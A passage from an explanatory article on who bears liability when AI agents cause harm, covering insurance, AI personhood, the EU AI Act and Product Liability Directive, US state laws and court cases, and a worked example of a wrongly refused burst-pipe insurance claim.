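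Compulsory insurance pays victims before anyone settles who is to blame. Under a 2018 British law, if a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the car's insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This works because motor accidents are frequent, mostly independent and easy to price. AI failures may be none of these, especially when many companies' agents run on one model. Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so some businesses may already have less cover than they think.

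The most radical answer is to make the system itself a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Many AI and legal experts objected, and in 2020 the Parliament called legal personality for AI unnecessary. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

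Companies are legal persons without feelings, so making an AI agent a legal person isn't absurd. But if the fraud vendor could register its agent as a person with £1,000 in the bank, the woman could win her case and still lose £3,000, while the vendor kept its profits. Lawmakers could require each agent to carry enough insurance, but requiring the vendor to carry it would protect her just as well.

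### European rules

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It divides duties according to a company's role, and one company can have several roles.

| Role | In the insurance example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The AI developer | Document the model and tell firms that build on it what it can and can't do. For the most powerful models, also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. |
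| Provider of a high-risk system | The fraud vendor, if its agent counted as high-risk | Manage risks, test for accuracy, and design the system so that people can oversee it and it records events automatically. |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The insurer, on the same condition | Follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. |

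A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changes it becomes a provider and takes on a provider's duties. The provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help it needs from them. Both rules are sensible answers to the problem of many hands because they settle in advance who has to know what.

The condition in the table matters because the Act lists pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not claims for burst pipes. Most of the duties in the last two rows would not apply to the woman's claim. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Those for listed high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them until December 2027. The penalties for breaking the Act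 are mostly fines, which don't compensate the people harmed.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024 to replace one from 1985, covers compensation for harm caused by defective products. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from updates under its control. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. If several companies are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

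The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A company that has lost its logs may therefore be at a disadvantage in court, so every company in the chain has a reason to keep them.

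However, the directive covers only injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. If a faulty smart thermostat had let the woman's pipe freeze and burst, its maker could be strictly liable for the damage to her kitchen. If a faulty fraud agent costs her £4,000 by getting her claim refused, her loss is only financial, so she can't get compensation under the directive.

A second proposal, the Commission's AI Liability Directive of September 2022, might have helped. It would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI systems and to prove that a company's fault had led to a system's output. It could also have covered financial losses where national law already did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year. Claims like hers therefore depend on each country's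 ordinary law of contract and negligence.

Data protection law offers some help. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German agency that produces credit scores. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision, which EU law restricts, if the lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an insurer whose adjuster always follows the fraud score might not be able to claim that a person made the decision.

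### American law in 2026

State law mostly governs liability for AI in the United States. California has done the most to close the responsibility gap. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that somebody else was at fault.

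Another California law that took effect on the same day requires large developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. A similar New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Kolt points out that both laws mention conduct by models that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a human had committed it. This wording lets lawmakers describe what an agent did without deciding whether it can have intentions. OpenAI's 29 days of silence about the Medicare breach would have exceeded both limits, but the breach might not have counted as a reportable incident, because both laws focus on much more serious harm.

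American courts have begun to treat some AI software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether such software is a product.

Two other cases are closer to the burst pipe. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers who used it. If other courts accept that theory, a vendor could not always avoid liability by blaming its customer. In February 2025 a judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims brought by patients who said the insurer UnitedHealth had used an algorithm to cut off payment for care. But the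 judge let them pursue the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, which promised that doctors and other clinical staff would make such decisions.

### Who pays for the refused claim?

The woman with the burst pipe also has a contract, which gives her the strongest basis for a claim. She doesn't have to show which part of the chain failed, or that anybody was careless, only that her policy covered the damage. If the insurer accuses her of fraud, it has to prove the accusation. She pays in pounds, so British law presumably applies, and she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can order the insurer to pay. The insurer must also pay valid claims within a reasonable time, and may owe her extra if its delay caused further loss.

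The harder dispute is between the insurer and everybody else.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | Records needed to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | When the pipe burst, but not that her clock was wrong | Corrected the clock, if she had noticed | Original photographs, phone settings, the plumber's invoice and proof of payment |
| Fraud vendor | That dates in image files can be wrong, and how its agent used them | Treated a wrong date as a reason to ask questions | Version of the agent, its inputs, score and explanation, and tests with wrong dates |
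| AI developer | The model's general weaknesses, but nothing about her | Warned customers about known weaknesses | Model version, documentation, the request and the reply |
| Insurer | How many files each adjuster had, and the vendor's error rate if it had asked | Tested the vendor's agent, required a call before any refusal, or hired more staff | Contracts, test results, instructions, workloads and earlier complaints |
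| Adjuster | The score, a one-line explanation, and whatever was in the file | Compared the photographs with the invoice, or called her | What the screen displayed, how long the file was open, and the adjuster's training and targets |
| Bank and cloud provider | Almost nothing about the claim | Nothing relevant | Logs showing that their systems worked |

The general model, the fraud agent and the adjuster all had access to the plumber's invoice, which showed the correct date. If the summary left the date out, the insurer's instructions may have been at fault for not asking for it. If the summary included the date and the adjuster overlooked it, the adjuster made a mistake, but a predictable one for someone with sixty files to clear. Blaming only the adjuster would repeat what happened to Vasquez, with less evidence of misconduct.

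On these facts the insurer deserves most of the blame. It chose the vendor, set the workload and decided what the adjuster would see, and only the insurer could have changed all three. The vendor comes second if it knew that its agent was treating wrong dates as strong evidence of fraud and didn't tell the insurer. The developer comes a distant third unless it concealed a weakness in the model.

The company at fault may not bear most of the loss, because the companies' contracts usually decide how they share it. Suppose the vendor charges the insurer 10 pence a score, produces 100,000 scores a year for it, and has limited its liability to a year's fees. The vendor would owe at most £10,000, enough for two and a half claims like hers. If a fault affected hundreds of customers, the insurer might recover almost none of its losses.

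The records may also be gone. Even if the AI Act applied, it would require the insurer to keep logs for only six months, but in England people generally have six years to sue for breach of contract. The vendor may replace its agent every few weeks, and the developer may withdraw the model. By the time a case reaches court, it may be impossible to rerun the same system to investigate why the score was high. An insurer that expects disputes should copy the inputs, outputs and version numbers into the claim file on the day of the decision.

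Individual lawsuits also do little to correct an error that costs many people a modest sum each. If wrong dates lead the insurer to refuse 1,000 honest claims of £4,000 in a year, it keeps £4 million that it owes. If only one in ten of those customers complains and wins, it pays £400,000 and keeps £3.6 million. A regulator could find the pattern by auditing a sample of refused claims, without waiting for complaints from the other 900 customers, most of whom will never learn that the date on their photographs was the problem.
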